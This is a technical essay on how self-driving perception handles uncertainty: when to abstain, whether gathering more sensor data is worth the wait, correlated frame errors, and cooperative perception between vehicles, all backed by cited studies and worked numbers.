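A perception system can abstain on a single object, a region of the road, one sensor or a whole frame. This choice can greatly change how the car drives, even when the uncertainty is the same.

| Unit | Example | What the planner keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Possible pedestrian at 45 m" | All other objects | Cannot apply to an object that no detector proposed |
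| Region | "Lane between 40 and 50 m undecided" | Everything outside the region | Needs a record of what each sensor could observe |
| Sensor | "Ignore the camera in this fog" | Reports from the other sensors | Discards the sensor's correct detections too |
| Frame | "Reject this image" | Earlier tracks only, if there is no other sensor | Discards everything because of one problem |

Abstaining on individual objects suits the running example because the camera has detected a possible pedestrian. The planner can slow down for it while still using the confirmed positions of other vehicles.

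Region-level abstention handles cases where the view is poor and no detector proposes anything. Kim and Kim's system applies it to small blocks of three-dimensional space. A sensor that gets no return from a block contributes nothing to the estimate for that block. The system combines information from the sensors that do get a return, and abstains on blocks that no sensor covers. A car should slow down for an undecided region in its own lane, but may not need to for one behind a parked van on a side street. Regions can become too small to be useful. Maganti notes that abstaining pixel by pixel produces fragmented maps, while rejecting a whole image discards good predictions along with bad ones.

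Research on self-aware object detection, in which a detector also judges whether its input is fit to use, has focused most on whole-frame abstention. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) requires a detector to accept or reject each image. The paper argues that judging unfamiliarity box by box is ill-defined, because training images contain many unlabelled things in the background, and it is unclear whether the detector should count these as known.

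One method defines each detection's uncertainty as one minus its confidence, then averages the three lowest uncertainties in the image. For a detector trained on driving images, this average separated familiar from unfamiliar images with a score of 97.3, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Averaging over all detections scored only 84.1, probably because most detections are noise.

The test was fairly easy because the unfamiliar images, which included house numbers and wildlife, had no objects from the trained classes. A self-driving car more often encounters a normal street with one strange or half-hidden object. If the camera detects three cars with confidences of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89, the image's uncertainty is 0.08 and the system accepts the image, whatever score a possible pedestrian gets. On an empty road with no confident detections, the same formula gives a high uncertainty,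 so the system could reject a clear image.

The detector can also miss objects in an accepted image. According to Taylor and colleagues, one of Oksuz and colleagues' detectors missed 58.1% of the objects in street scenes from a different dataset.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on detections because a detector may produce no boxes for a heavily blurred image, just as it would for an empty road. They train a small network to measure how far an image is from clean ones in terms of blur, noise and similar damage, regardless of what it shows. On the same 50-to-100 scale, the network scored 88.6 for the mildest artificial damage and 97.1 for the worst, compared with 52.9 and 77.7 for the best monitor based on detector confidence.

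Real weather was harder for the monitor, which scored from 64 to 91 across three driving datasets, and from 72 to 97 after training with artificial weather. The monitor also measures image quality rather than detector error. Some degraded images are still usable, and a detector can fail on a clean one. In a car with several sensors, the monitor is naturally suited to reducing trust in one camera rather than rejecting the whole scene. Lidar and radar can still supply detections, and the planner can treat regions that only the camera covers as undecided.

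Rejecting a whole frame is hard to justify when only one object is in doubt. An average nuScenes frame has about 31 labelled objects. If each had an independent 1% chance of being doubtful enough for abstention, a system that rejected the frame whenever any object was in doubt would reject about 27% of frames. If the system abstained only on the doubtful object, the planner could still use the other 30, and the car would need to slow only if the doubtful object could enter its path.

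## Deciding whether more data is worth the wait

When the chance of an obstacle lies between the two thresholds, slowing has a lower expected loss than proceeding or braking hard. The car can also collect more sensor data before it chooses. The extra data helps only if it could change what the car does and arrives in time for the car to act on it.

### The value of another look

The value of information is the expected reduction in cost from seeing data before acting. If $L(a)$ is the cost of action $a$ and $z$ is the result of the look, then

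$$V=\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)]-\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid z]\Big].$$

The first term is the expected cost of the best action now. The second is the expected cost if the car sees $z$ first, then takes the best action for that result. Looking is worthwhile if $V$ exceeds the cost of looking. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces the idea to the statisticians Blackwell, Lindley and DeGroot and the decision analyst Ronald Howard.

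With the earlier losses of 1000 for a miss, 5 for needless hard braking and 1 for slowing, and a 5% chance of an obstacle, the expected loss is 50 for proceeding, 4.75 for braking and 1 for slowing. Without more data, the car should therefore slow. Suppose a further look adds a loss of 0.2, detects 99% of obstacles and wrongly reports one on 10% of clear roads.

| Result | Probability | Chance of an obstacle afterwards | Best action | Contribution to expected cost |
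|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle reported | 14.45% | 34% | Slow | 0.14 |
| Nothing reported | 85.55% | 0.06% | Proceed | 0.50 |

The two contributions add up to 0.64, so $V$ is 0.36. Adding the 0.2 for the look itself brings the expected loss to 0.84, which is less than the loss from slowing at once.

If the look detects only 97% of obstacles, an empty result still leaves a 0.18% chance that one is there, which is above the 0.1% threshold for proceeding. The car should then slow down whatever the look shows, so the look has no value. In this example, a look needs a detection rate above 98.3% to have any value and above 98.7% to be worth the wait. False reports matter much less, since doubling their rate to 20% raises the expected loss only from 0.84 to 0.94.

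A single missed obstacle can determine whether a check is worth running. In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) fitted a golf cart with a radar and a camera. The camera software confirms a radar target if that part of the image contains enough edges. On hand-labelled images, it confirmed 158 of 159 obstacles, but also 80 of 158 cases with no obstacle. With the costs above and a 5% chance of an obstacle, this check has a value of about 0.15. It takes only 0.121 ms to compute, so it seems well worth running. But its value would have been zero if it had missed two of the 159 obstacles instead of one, and the sample is too small to tell which of those miss rates is closer to the true one.

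### When extra perception makes the decision worse

In the formula, $V$ is never negative, because the car can always ignore the result. This assumes that the software correctly interprets new data and combines them with what it already has.

Xu gives an example in which more data leads to a worse decision. A truck in the next lane brakes, and the car sees a chance to change lanes. But the truck may be braking because a vehicle hidden behind it is cutting in. In Xu's numbers, a car that never observes the truck stays in its lane and has an expected loss of 0. A car that observes the braking but ignores what it implies changes lanes and has an expected loss of 0.02.

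Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often extra perception harms a braking decision. They ran the same camera detector at low and high resolution on recorded driving data and compared the resulting commands with what the labelled scene required. The higher resolution changed the braking loss in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames, and it made the loss worse in 40% of those, mostly through needless braking. Across all their datasets and driving controllers, 34% to 62% of the changes were harmful.

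On a larger set of 850 scenes, using high resolution for every frame did not reliably reduce the loss, partly because the high-resolution result replaced the low-resolution one instead of adding to it. Using high resolution only for the best frames, chosen with hindsight and limited to one in five, reduced the loss by 31%. These tests scored single decisions on recordings, and Cong and Luong could not establish whether the gains would hold over a whole drive.

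A car needs to identify which uncertainties matter before it spends time resolving them. The simulated system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* samples several plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much identifying the true one would improve the car's plan. An uncertain object on a side street scores low because the plan is the same with or without it.

### How long the car can wait

A car at distance $d$ and speed $v$ that can brake at deceleration $a$ after a reaction delay $t_r$ can hold its speed for

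$$t=\frac{d}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}-t_r.$$

In the running example (45 m at 15 m/s), with 0.3 s for the computer and brakes to respond, the time available is:

| Braking | Braking distance | Time to decide | Frames at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 28.1 m | 0.8 s | 8 |
| 8 m/s² | 14.1 m | 1.8 s | 17 |

The second row assumes an emergency stop on a dry road. A planner that waits for 17 frames has used up every gentler option.

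Both figures depend heavily on the road and the reaction delay. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a friction coefficient of 0.25 as an example of wet asphalt. Its formula then gives a braking distance of 47 m from 15 m/s, so the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes at once. The paper also cites average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 s for Google and Mercedes-Benz automated vehicles in California. Such a delay would cut the number of frames in the first row from eight to at most three.

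Vassilev and colleagues use the deadline to test perception. As a car approaches a stop sign, the average confidence of five detectors must reach 0.75 before the remaining distance equals the stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level. Engineers can also state the deadline in frames. In a scenario with a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that stops tracking the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

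### Wald's sequential test

A car that can afford eight frames does not have to use all eight. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, checks after every observation whether the evidence is already strong enough. As *Wald-Kernel* (2015) sets out, it adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios,

$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(z_i\mid\text{obstacle})}{P(z_i\mid\text{clear})},$$

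and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. Between the limits, it takes another observation.

The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. Suppose the chance of an obstacle is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each independent frame favours an obstacle by 3 to 1, which multiplies the odds by 3. The chance is 98.4% after five frames and 99.5% after six, so reaching 99% takes six frames, or 0.6 s at 10 Hz.

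Six frames is the best case because it assumes that every frame agrees. Suppose the detector reports an obstacle in 75% of frames when one is there and in 25% when the road is clear. Each report then triples the odds of an obstacle, and each frame without a report divides them by three. If an obstacle is there, the net gain averages one tripling every two frames, so reaching 99% takes about 12 frames. That is 1.2 s, longer than the 0.8 s available before the car must brake at 4 m/s².

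However, the car may not need to reach 99%. With the cost thresholds from the earlier example, three agreeing frames raise the chance from 20% to above 80%, which is enough to justify hard braking. To proceed, the car needs the chance to fall from 20% to below 0.1%, which takes six frames that each favour a clear road by 3 to 1.

Sequential tests can need up to 50% fewer observations on average than fixed-length tests of similar accuracy, according to *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation* (2026). But Wald's test has no deadline, and *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that it could in principle continue forever. The usual remedy is to truncate the test. *A Sequential Detection and Tracking of Very Low SNR Objects* (2023), which looks for faint objects over several frames, forces a decision at the last frame if the evidence is still between the limits. For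 a car, the braking calculation sets the last frame, and the forced decision should be the action with the lowest expected loss at that point, which will often be to slow or brake rather than to pick the likelier of "obstacle" and "clear".

Some observations don't help the decision even if they arrive before the deadline. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies a simplified choice between two rewards, one of uncertain value, in which the decision maker has to move to collect either. Waiting is often best when the options are hard to tell apart and delay carries little penalty. For some of these problems, the paper derives an upper limit, set in advance, on the number of observations that could be useful.

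### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

The six-frame calculation multiplies the evidence from each frame, which is correct only if the frames' errors are independent. Consecutive frames from one sensor show nearly the same scene from nearly the same place, so whatever caused an error in one frame is often still there in the next.

How much error successive frames share depends on the cause. *The missing link* (2021) compares two reasons why a system might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. Errors from rain can be treated as independent because the drops differ in every frame, but errors from a reflective car body recur in every frame. *Failing to Learn* (2017) observed that detections often flicker between frames even when little has moved, so some errors do average out.

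The misses that matter most tend to occur in consecutive frames. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) tested a lidar detector on 25,200 recorded frames. In 17 of them, the detector missed an object in a way that could have caused a severe collision. Those 17 frames came from three events, which lasted 1.1 s on average at five frames a second, longer than the 0.8 s in the running example. The detector missed about 10% of objects overall, so if its misses had been independent, the probability of six in a row would have been about one in a million.

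A safety calculation that assumes errors are independent from frame to frame can therefore be far too optimistic. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) makes this assumption when it estimates that a detector with 90% recall would take an average of 1.1 frames to find a person. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) found that in simulated car-following, the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the average detection rate. Once the car ahead was detected about 75% of the time, detecting it more often made no difference.

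A simple formula gives the size of the effect. If the frames' errors are Gaussian and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table starts from a 20% chance of an obstacle and assumes that each of six frames, taken alone, favours an obstacle by 3 to 1.

| Six frames | Worth in independent frames | Chance of an obstacle |
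|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 99.5% |
| One sensor, $\rho$ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 62% |
| One sensor, $\rho$ = 0.8 | 1.2 | 48% |
| Two sensors with three frames each, $\rho$ = 0.5 within each sensor and 0 between them | 3 | 87% |

With $\rho$ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of frames from one sensor gives only as much information as two independent frames, and the chance never rises above 69%. A faster sensor doesn't solve this, because each frame would be even more like the one before it. The nuScenes lidar, for example, spins at 20 Hz, which would double the number of frames in 0.8 s but also make them more alike.

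Movement helps because it changes the view. To decide how far apart test images should be, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assumed that images are strongly correlated when the car has moved less than 1 m and only weakly correlated after 10 m. They call this choice ad hoc. Under that assumption, the eight frames in the running example, which span about 12 m, contain perhaps two nearly independent views.

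The last row of the table shows why a second sensor can be worth more than extra frames from the first, but it optimistically assumes zero correlation between sensors. In Cao and colleagues' data, the camera detector found 42% of all labelled pedestrians but only 27% of those the lidar detector had missed, so the second sensor still helped, but much less than its overall detection rate would suggest. Similarly, Gottschalk and colleagues found that giving small image classifiers different views of the same object reduced their shared errors more than separate training data or special training did, but did not eliminate them.

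Possenti and colleagues list a frozen frame as one software fault. If a camera delivers the same image six times, it has provided only one frame of evidence, so the software should check that the image has changed before counting it as new evidence.

### The objection that waiting causes crashes

One objection is that hesitation is dangerous. A car that holds its speed while it gathers data may brake too late, and one that slows unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

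Late braking is a serious risk. In motorway tests described in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

The cost model adds the risk of waiting to the expected cost of looking. Suppose staying at full speed while waiting for the look would leave the car unable to avoid a real obstacle 1% of the time. With a 5% chance of an obstacle, this adds 1000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the expected cost, which rises from 0.84 to 1.34. Slowing at once is then better, since its cost is 1. A risk of about 0.3% would be enough to cancel the benefit of looking.

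The risk of a rear-end collision depends on how closely the car behind is following. Oboril and colleagues considered two cars travelling at 130 km/h, with the front car braking at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm. If the alarm lasts one second, a severe collision happens only if the rear car is within 20 m, a gap of about 0.6 s. This suggests that brief false alarms rarely cause severe crashes on motorways, but the analysis leaves out minor ones.

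When another vehicle is following closely, slowing has a higher expected loss, so looking first is more valuable. Suppose slowing carries a 1% chance of a rear-end crash with a loss of 200. The expected loss from slowing then rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold for proceeding rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The look that detects 97% of obstacles had no value without the follower, but now finding nothing justifies proceeding, and looking first reduces the expected loss from 3 to 2.1. A car that can sense the vehicle behind it should adjust these losses as it drives.

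A developer would need to estimate how much harm perception errors actually do. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers a starting point by measuring two kinds of harm separately, the speed a car loses to phantom objects and the hardest braking it needs after a missed detection.

### Slowing first to gain time

Slowing and looking are not exclusive. If the car in the running example begins to brake gently at 2 m/s² as soon as the sensors conflict, it has more time before it must brake harder:

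| Harder braking, if needed | Time to decide at constant speed | Time to decide while slowing at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.8 s (8 frames) | 1.9 s (18 frames) |
| 8 m/s² | 1.8 s (17 frames) | 2.9 s (29 frames) |

Both columns include the 0.3 s reaction delay. In the first row, the car is still travelling at nearly 12 m/s when the time runs out, so it will have lost only about a fifth of its speed if the road turns out to be clear.

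A planner could combine the calculations in this order:

1. Estimate the chance of an obstacle, counting correlated frames only for what they add, and find the action with the lowest expected cost.
2. Calculate how long the car can hold its speed and still stop with acceptable braking.
3. For each available look, check whether any result would change the action. If none would, commit to the cheapest action now.
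4. If a useful look can finish in time, and its value exceeds its cost and the risk of delay, hold speed and wait for it.
5. If the useful look would take too long, slow first and recalculate the time available.
6. When the time runs out, take the cheapest action on the evidence so far.

In the running example, the chance of a pedestrian after five empty lidar frames was about 7%, so slowing has the lowest expected loss. Suppose a radar detects 80% of pedestrians and gives a false return 1% of the time. A return would raise the chance to 86% and justify hard braking, while no return would lower it to 1.5%, so the car would keep slowing.

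If slowing always avoids a collision, this radar look is worth only 0.02, because the car is slowing anyway. If slowing fails in 1% of cases with a real pedestrian, the look is worth 0.58, because a radar return would make the car brake hard when it needs to.

Collecting the five lidar frames has also used 0.5 s of the original 0.8 s. Braking gently now extends the remaining time by 0.4 s, from 0.3 to 0.7 s. The same braking at the first sign of conflict would have added 1.1 s.

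## Getting more data from the car's own sensors and from other vehicles

If the car in the running example is already slowing gently, it has about 0.7 s to collect more data before it must brake harder. Only some sources can provide data in that time, and they resolve different kinds of uncertainty. For example, a denser lidar scan helps if too few beams reached the pedestrian, but not if a van is in the way.

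| Source | What the car asks for | Rough time | Doubt it can remove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted second look | More measurements in one direction | One frame (0.1 s) or less | Whether the first look was too coarse | The cause of the first error may still be there |
| Cleaning or recalibration | A sensor that works properly | Seconds or longer | Whether dirt or misalignment caused the conflict | Usually too late for the current decision |
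| Movement | A view from another place | Seconds | What is behind an obstruction | The car may move into traffic |
| Microphones | The sound of a hidden vehicle | Continuous | Whether a vehicle is approaching round a corner | Quiet road users and the car's own noise |
| Other vehicles and roadside units | Their view of a region | 0.1 s or more | Whether they can detect a hidden object | Delay, position errors or nobody nearby |

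### A second look in one direction

Most lidars spread their beams in a fixed pattern, but programmable ones can concentrate them in chosen areas. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025) describes a system that predicts from past frames where objects will be, then scans densely there and sparsely elsewhere. This saves energy, but an object that has just come into view doesn't appear in past frames, so it gets few beams.

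*CARE* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the camera to fill this gap. It divides the lidar's field of view into 16,384 directions and measures only a fixed share of them. It predicts where each tracked object will be next and excludes every camera detection that matches a prediction. It then reserves 30% of its measurements for the directions of the remaining detections, such as a pedestrian whom only the camera has detected.

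They tested this on 4,148 first appearances of objects in nuScenes. With 10% or 20% of the full scan available, the method detected 5.2 percentage points more of these objects in their first labelled frame than a scan guided only by past tracks. With 35% available, it detected 4.3 points more. These gains are substantial because even a full scan detected only about a quarter of the objects. There was a trade-off with overall object detection, which varied with the scanning budget.

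The nuScenes test discarded points from recorded full scans, so it shows how to use a small number of beams well, not how much a car would gain from a denser scan than normal. The method also ran on a real vehicle, and in a driving simulation it detected a hidden pedestrian earlier than the scan guided by past tracks did.

An optional part of the method frees beams by scanning parked or receding objects less often, but only beyond a guard distance of $2(2+2v)$ metres, where $v$ is the speed in m/s (64 m at 15 m/s). Without this limit, detection of nearby objects fell by 1.8 points at the smallest budget.

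A car can also change a sensor's settings. *Working condition classification for sensor fusion* (Georges and Al-Mamun, 2021), an Intel patent, describes a system that uses one sensor's output to detect a condition that impairs another, then changes the second sensor's resolution, sampling rate or sensitivity. The patent reports no tests. In the running example, higher resolution would put more beams on the pedestrian, and higher sensitivity might pick up a weak return from dark clothing. A higher sampling rate would probably help least, because successive frames tend to repeat the same errors.

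### Radar-guided camera verification

A second look is fastest when one sensor supplies the exact location for another to examine. In Akula and colleagues' golf cart, the radar reports targets up to 25 m ahead and the camera checks them. A target counts as confirmed after it appears in three consecutive radar updates, which removes most ghost returns. The software then projects the target's position into the camera image and examines only the patch around it, which covers 4.3% of the image for a target at 8 m and 1.3% at 25 m.

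The check passes the target if edges (sharp changes in brightness) make up at least 2.5% of the patch. It doesn't try to recognise the object. The cart brakes if a target 3 to 25 m away passes the check and the time to collision is below 3.5 s. The camera check is almost instant, so most of the delay comes from waiting for the three radar updates.

The edge threshold determines which errors the check makes. The table gives results for 317 patches that one of the researchers labelled by hand.

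| Minimum share of edge pixels | Obstacles missed, of 159 | Empty patches passed, of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 143 |
| 2.5% (used on the cart) | 1 | 80 |
| 8% | 29 | 24 |

The 8% threshold gives the best balance by standard measures of accuracy, but it misses 18% of obstacles, which is far too many for emergency braking.

Akula and colleagues also tested the whole braking system. In 33 staged threats at 20 to 30 km/h, including pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, the cart braked every time. That result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. The cart braked needlessly in all three sessions where objects stood near it but outside its path. It also braked in 29 of 33 sessions of ordinary driving, and a manual review found a real obstacle in its path each time. They did not compare the system with radar alone, so the tests don't show how much needless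 braking the camera prevented.

In the evening, only 27% of the patches that passed the check contained an obstacle, compared with about 77% by day, probably because the evening sample had fewer obstacles (14 in 92 patches). Akula and colleagues blame extra edges from street lights and reflections, but by their figures the check passed about half of the empty patches at both times, 38 of 78 in the evening and 42 of 80 by day.

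The check can't tell an obstacle from a textured background, and it may reject a smooth object. A corrugated metal sheet 10.7 m away failed the check because only 0.3% of its patch contained edges. In the running example, the camera would instead supply a direction, and the radar software would search there for a return too weak to appear on its normal list. The search would need to reach farther than the cart's 25 m, since a car at 15 m/s needs almost that distance to react and brake firmly.

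### Cleaning and recalibration

If a camera's lens is dirty, taking another image repeats the error. Software can often recognise dirt because the dirt stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. Xu and Sankar (2026) note in *Evidence of Absence* that systems typically disable a camera when they detect that it is dirty, and rely on other sensors.

Cleaning a sensor usually takes seconds, and washer fluid can blur the view in the meantime, so cleaning after a conflict has arisen can only help with later decisions. A car should therefore clean a sensor as soon as its image starts to deteriorate.

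Recalibration is also slow, because the car needs suitable scenery and must check the new values before using them. Recalibration matters most for targeted looks at close range. If the software misjudges the sideways offset between radar and camera by 10 cm, the patch shifts by 1.9° for a target 3 m away but by only 0.2° at 25 m. Akula and colleagues call calibration accuracy their system's largest limitation.

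### Moving to get a better view

No sensor setting will reveal a pedestrian behind a van, but moving the car might. Suppose the van's side is a distance $g$ to the right of the sensor's path, and its front corner is a distance $s$ ahead of the sensor. At a distance $b$ beyond that corner, the sensor can observe a strip of width

$$h=\frac{gb}{s}$$

to the right of the line along the van's side. With $g$ = 1.5 m and $b$ = 2 m, the strip is 0.3 m wide when the corner is 10 m ahead and 1 m wide when it is 3 m ahead. If the car first moves 1 m to the left, it gets the same 1 m strip when the corner is still 5 m ahead. At 5 m/s, that gives it an extra 0.4 s.

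Creeping forward at a blind junction is riskier because the bumper is ahead of the sensors. If a roof sensor is 2 m behind the bumper, the car may have to stick out 2 m past a wall before the sensor can observe the crossing road.

A planner can include this exposure in the expected cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a hidden vehicle is approaching, $e$ the chance that it hits the car's exposed front, and $m$ the chance that the car still fails to detect it and pulls out. With $C_t$ for lost time and $C_M$ for a collision, creeping costs about

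$$C_t+p\,(e+m)\,C_M.$$

If $C_t$ = 0.2, $p$ = 5%, $C_M$ = 1000 and both $e$ and $m$ are 1%, creeping has an expected cost of 1.2, which is better than taking another route at a cost of 3. If $e$ rises to 5%, the expected cost of creeping rises to 3.2 and the other route is better.

*Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey, adds that the new view must still be valid when the car acts on it. For example, a gap in traffic may close within two seconds of the car detecting it.

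To estimate $e$, planners must account for traffic they cannot observe. Many do this by placing imaginary vehicles, called phantom vehicles, in hidden regions. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several such methods, including one that treats the encounter as a game against a hidden opponent.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) tested a related safety rule in a simulation where a car approached the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle hidden behind it. The planner looked 5 s ahead and replanned every 0.2 s. When it considered only visible vehicles, the car could not stop in time. The proposed planner accepted a path only if the car could still brake fully after one more planning cycle, and the car stopped in time. The experiment did not test whether moving to improve the view is worthwhile.

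The same rule limits how fast the car can creep forward. If the car can confirm only 1 m of free road ahead and brakes at 4 m/s² after a 0.2 s delay, it can go no faster than 2.1 m/s.

### Listening round corners

Sound bends around corners and reflects off walls, so microphones can pick up a vehicle before any camera, lidar or radar can. When a vehicle can be heard but does not appear in the image, Xu and Sankar treat this as evidence that it is hidden.

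This evidence is weaker when the camera detector misses more visible vehicles. Suppose a sound is equally likely to come from a hidden or a visible vehicle. With clean images, the detector missed 4% of visible vehicles straight ahead, so if it finds no vehicle, there is a 96% chance that the sound came from a hidden one. Under the worst artificial noise, it missed 97%, and that chance falls to 51%.

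Tests of the system used existing recordings from a car with 56 microphones on its roof at five blind junctions. The main test used 83 recordings made while the car was stationary. A hidden vehicle approached in 42 of them, and the other 41 had no hazard. The warning time below is the average before the vehicle came into view.

| Method | Warning time | Approaches detected | False alarms per hour |
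|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sound classifier | 2.29 s | 100% | 350 |
| Same classifier, sustained sounds only | 1.88 s | 88% | 185 |
| Xu and Sankar | 1.69 s | 88% | 107 |

A rate of 107 false alarms an hour means one every 34 seconds. The estimate is imprecise because the hazard-free recordings total only about six minutes and contain about 11 false alarms. The 95% interval runs from 19 to 214 an hour.

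The improvement over the earlier classifier came from a better rule for raising the alarm. Removing the reasoning about empty images changed none of the figures in the table, because every approaching vehicle was out of view. That reasoning mattered only when Xu and Sankar artificially degraded the images of vehicles already in view. In that test, the combined system still registered at least 87% of hazards, while the camera alone fell to 3%.

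The microphones were much less useful for working out where a vehicle was and how soon it would arrive. While the vehicle was hidden, its estimated direction depended on the shape of the junction rather than on the side it came from. The rate at which the sound grew louder had a correlation of only 0.07 with the time to arrival, although in theory it gives that time. It did help to distinguish background noise from vehicles less than three seconds away.

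The largest problem was the car's own noise. In recordings made while the car was moving, the system detected only 29% of approaches. Performance also fell when a classifier was tested at a junction that was not in its training recordings. It detected 76% of approaches there and raised 282 false alarms an hour.

Xu and Sankar designed the system to warn a driver, and did not test it as a basis for braking or steering. Bicycles, e-scooters and electric cars make little noise, and a pedestrian makes even less, so the system would not help in the running example. It may be most useful in a stationary car that is about to creep into a junction. A warning would raise $p$ in the creeping formula, but the absence of a warning should lower $p$ only for noisy vehicles.

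### Requesting data from other vehicles

Another vehicle or a roadside unit may have a clear view of a place that is hidden from the car. Sending all its sensor data to the car would take too much bandwidth, so researchers have looked for ways to send only the useful parts. Early systems such as Who2com and When2com chose which vehicles to contact. Where2comm (2022) used a confidence map to choose which regions to send. *HydraCollab* (2026) explains that this map highlights areas likely to contain objects and leaves out the background. According to *Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception* (2025), a later system, CoSDH, targets areas that the receiving car has not observed.

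Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRA*, let the receiving car make the request:

1. **Confidence map.** Each nearby vehicle divides its overhead map into cells and sends its confidence $c_j$ for every cell.
2. **Request.** The car calculates its own need as $1-c_0$, where $c_0$ is its own confidence, and scores each vehicle's offer as $(1-c_0)\,c_j$. It requests each cell only from the vehicle with the highest score.
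3. **Selected reply.** Each vehicle sends its learned features for the requested cells.
4. **Alignment.** Each vehicle also sends its detections. A network compares them with the car's own and shifts them to correct for position errors.
5. **Fusion.** The car combines the features with its own, detects objects, adds the corrected detections and removes duplicates.

If the car's confidence at the pedestrian's position is 0.2, its need is 0.8. A vehicle with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.72 and a roadside unit with 0.6 scores 0.48, so the car requests the features from the vehicle. Because the car requests each cell from only one source, the amount of feature data hardly grows with the number of vehicles nearby, but the car cannot compare two sets of features for the same cell.

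In this scheme, low confidence can mean either that a vehicle has no view of a place or that it has a clear view and found nothing there. A vehicle that could confirm that the road at 45 m is empty would therefore report low confidence, and the car would have little reason to ask it for data. The method can find missed pedestrians, but it is poorly suited to showing that a reported pedestrian does not exist. For that, vehicles would also need to send maps of the free space they observe.

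#### Accuracy and bandwidth

In *Where Demand Meets Supply*, Yan (2026) tested a similar method under strict limits on data. The method multiplies a map of what the car needs by a map of what another vehicle can supply, then sends only the cells with the highest products. The figures below are average precision on OPV2V, a simulated dataset. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least 0.7.

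| Data per vehicle per frame | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None (car alone) | 61.4 |
| 16 KiB | 75.3 |
| 64 KiB | 80.8 |
| 256 KiB | 81.5 |
| 1,024 KiB | 81.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 64 KiB, which holds only 64 of the map's 8,448 cells. Sending that much ten times a second takes about 5 Mbit/s per vehicle. On DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings from a car and a roadside unit, the gain at 64 KiB was much smaller, from 43.7 to 44.6. Chen and colleagues' method raised the score on the same dataset from 44.6 to 63.6, but it used an average of 2.84 MB per frame, over 40 times as much data.

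Taking the car's needs into account made little difference to accuracy. The OPV2V score at 64 KiB was 80.8 when the other vehicles considered those needs and 80.7 when each vehicle ignored them and sent the cells it rated most useful. Even when the vehicles considered the car's needs, about half of the cells they sent covered objects the car had already detected.

Yan's data count may also be too low. The paper says that neither map is sent over the radio link, but it doesn't explain how another vehicle can multiply its own map by the car's map without receiving it. Sending the car's map at one byte per cell would add about 8 KiB.

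A better request would also depend on where the car is going. *SRA-CP* (2025) uses the car's planned path and speed to work out which regions matter for safety, so a hidden spot on a side street gets less bandwidth than one in the car's lane. In *Situation Awareness for Intelligent Data Distribution in Connected Vehicles*, Dettinger, Narla and Weyrich (2026) suggest first classifying the traffic situation, for example as an intersection with a blocked view. Their classifier was right in 61% of real images but only 34.5% at night, and took about 0.37 s, roughly half the time left in the running example. They did not test sending requests.

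#### Position errors and delay

Data from another vehicle are useful only if the car knows where that vehicle was when it recorded them. Chen and colleagues added random errors to the vehicles' reported positions and headings. The table uses the same strict measure as before and gives the error sizes as standard deviations.

| Error | Simulated: Where2comm | Simulated: CoRA | Real: Where2comm | Real: CoRA |
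|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 86.6 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| 0.2 m and 0.2° | 71.6 | 78.2 | 44.9 | 59.8 |
| 0.4 m and 0.4° | 54.4 | 72.0 | 33.0 | 58.6 |
| 0.6 m and 0.6° | 39.0 | 65.4 | 16.5 | 58.0 |
| Car alone | 68.5 | 68.5 | 44.6 | 44.6 |

Where2comm did worse than the car alone on both datasets once the position error reached 0.4 m. CoRA was much more robust, but at 0.6 m on the simulated data it also did worse than the car alone. The paper's introduction attributes the score of 86.6 to "extremely adverse conditions", but its results list that score under no position error.

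Delayed data lowers performance further. With the 0.6 m position error on simulated data, a delay of 100 ms lowered CoRA's score from 65.2 to 56.8, and 300 ms lowered it to 36.5. The test does not show how much delay the method could tolerate with accurate positions. Yan delayed one vehicle's data by up to 500 ms and found that the new method still outperformed three others, one of which did worse than the car using only its own sensors.

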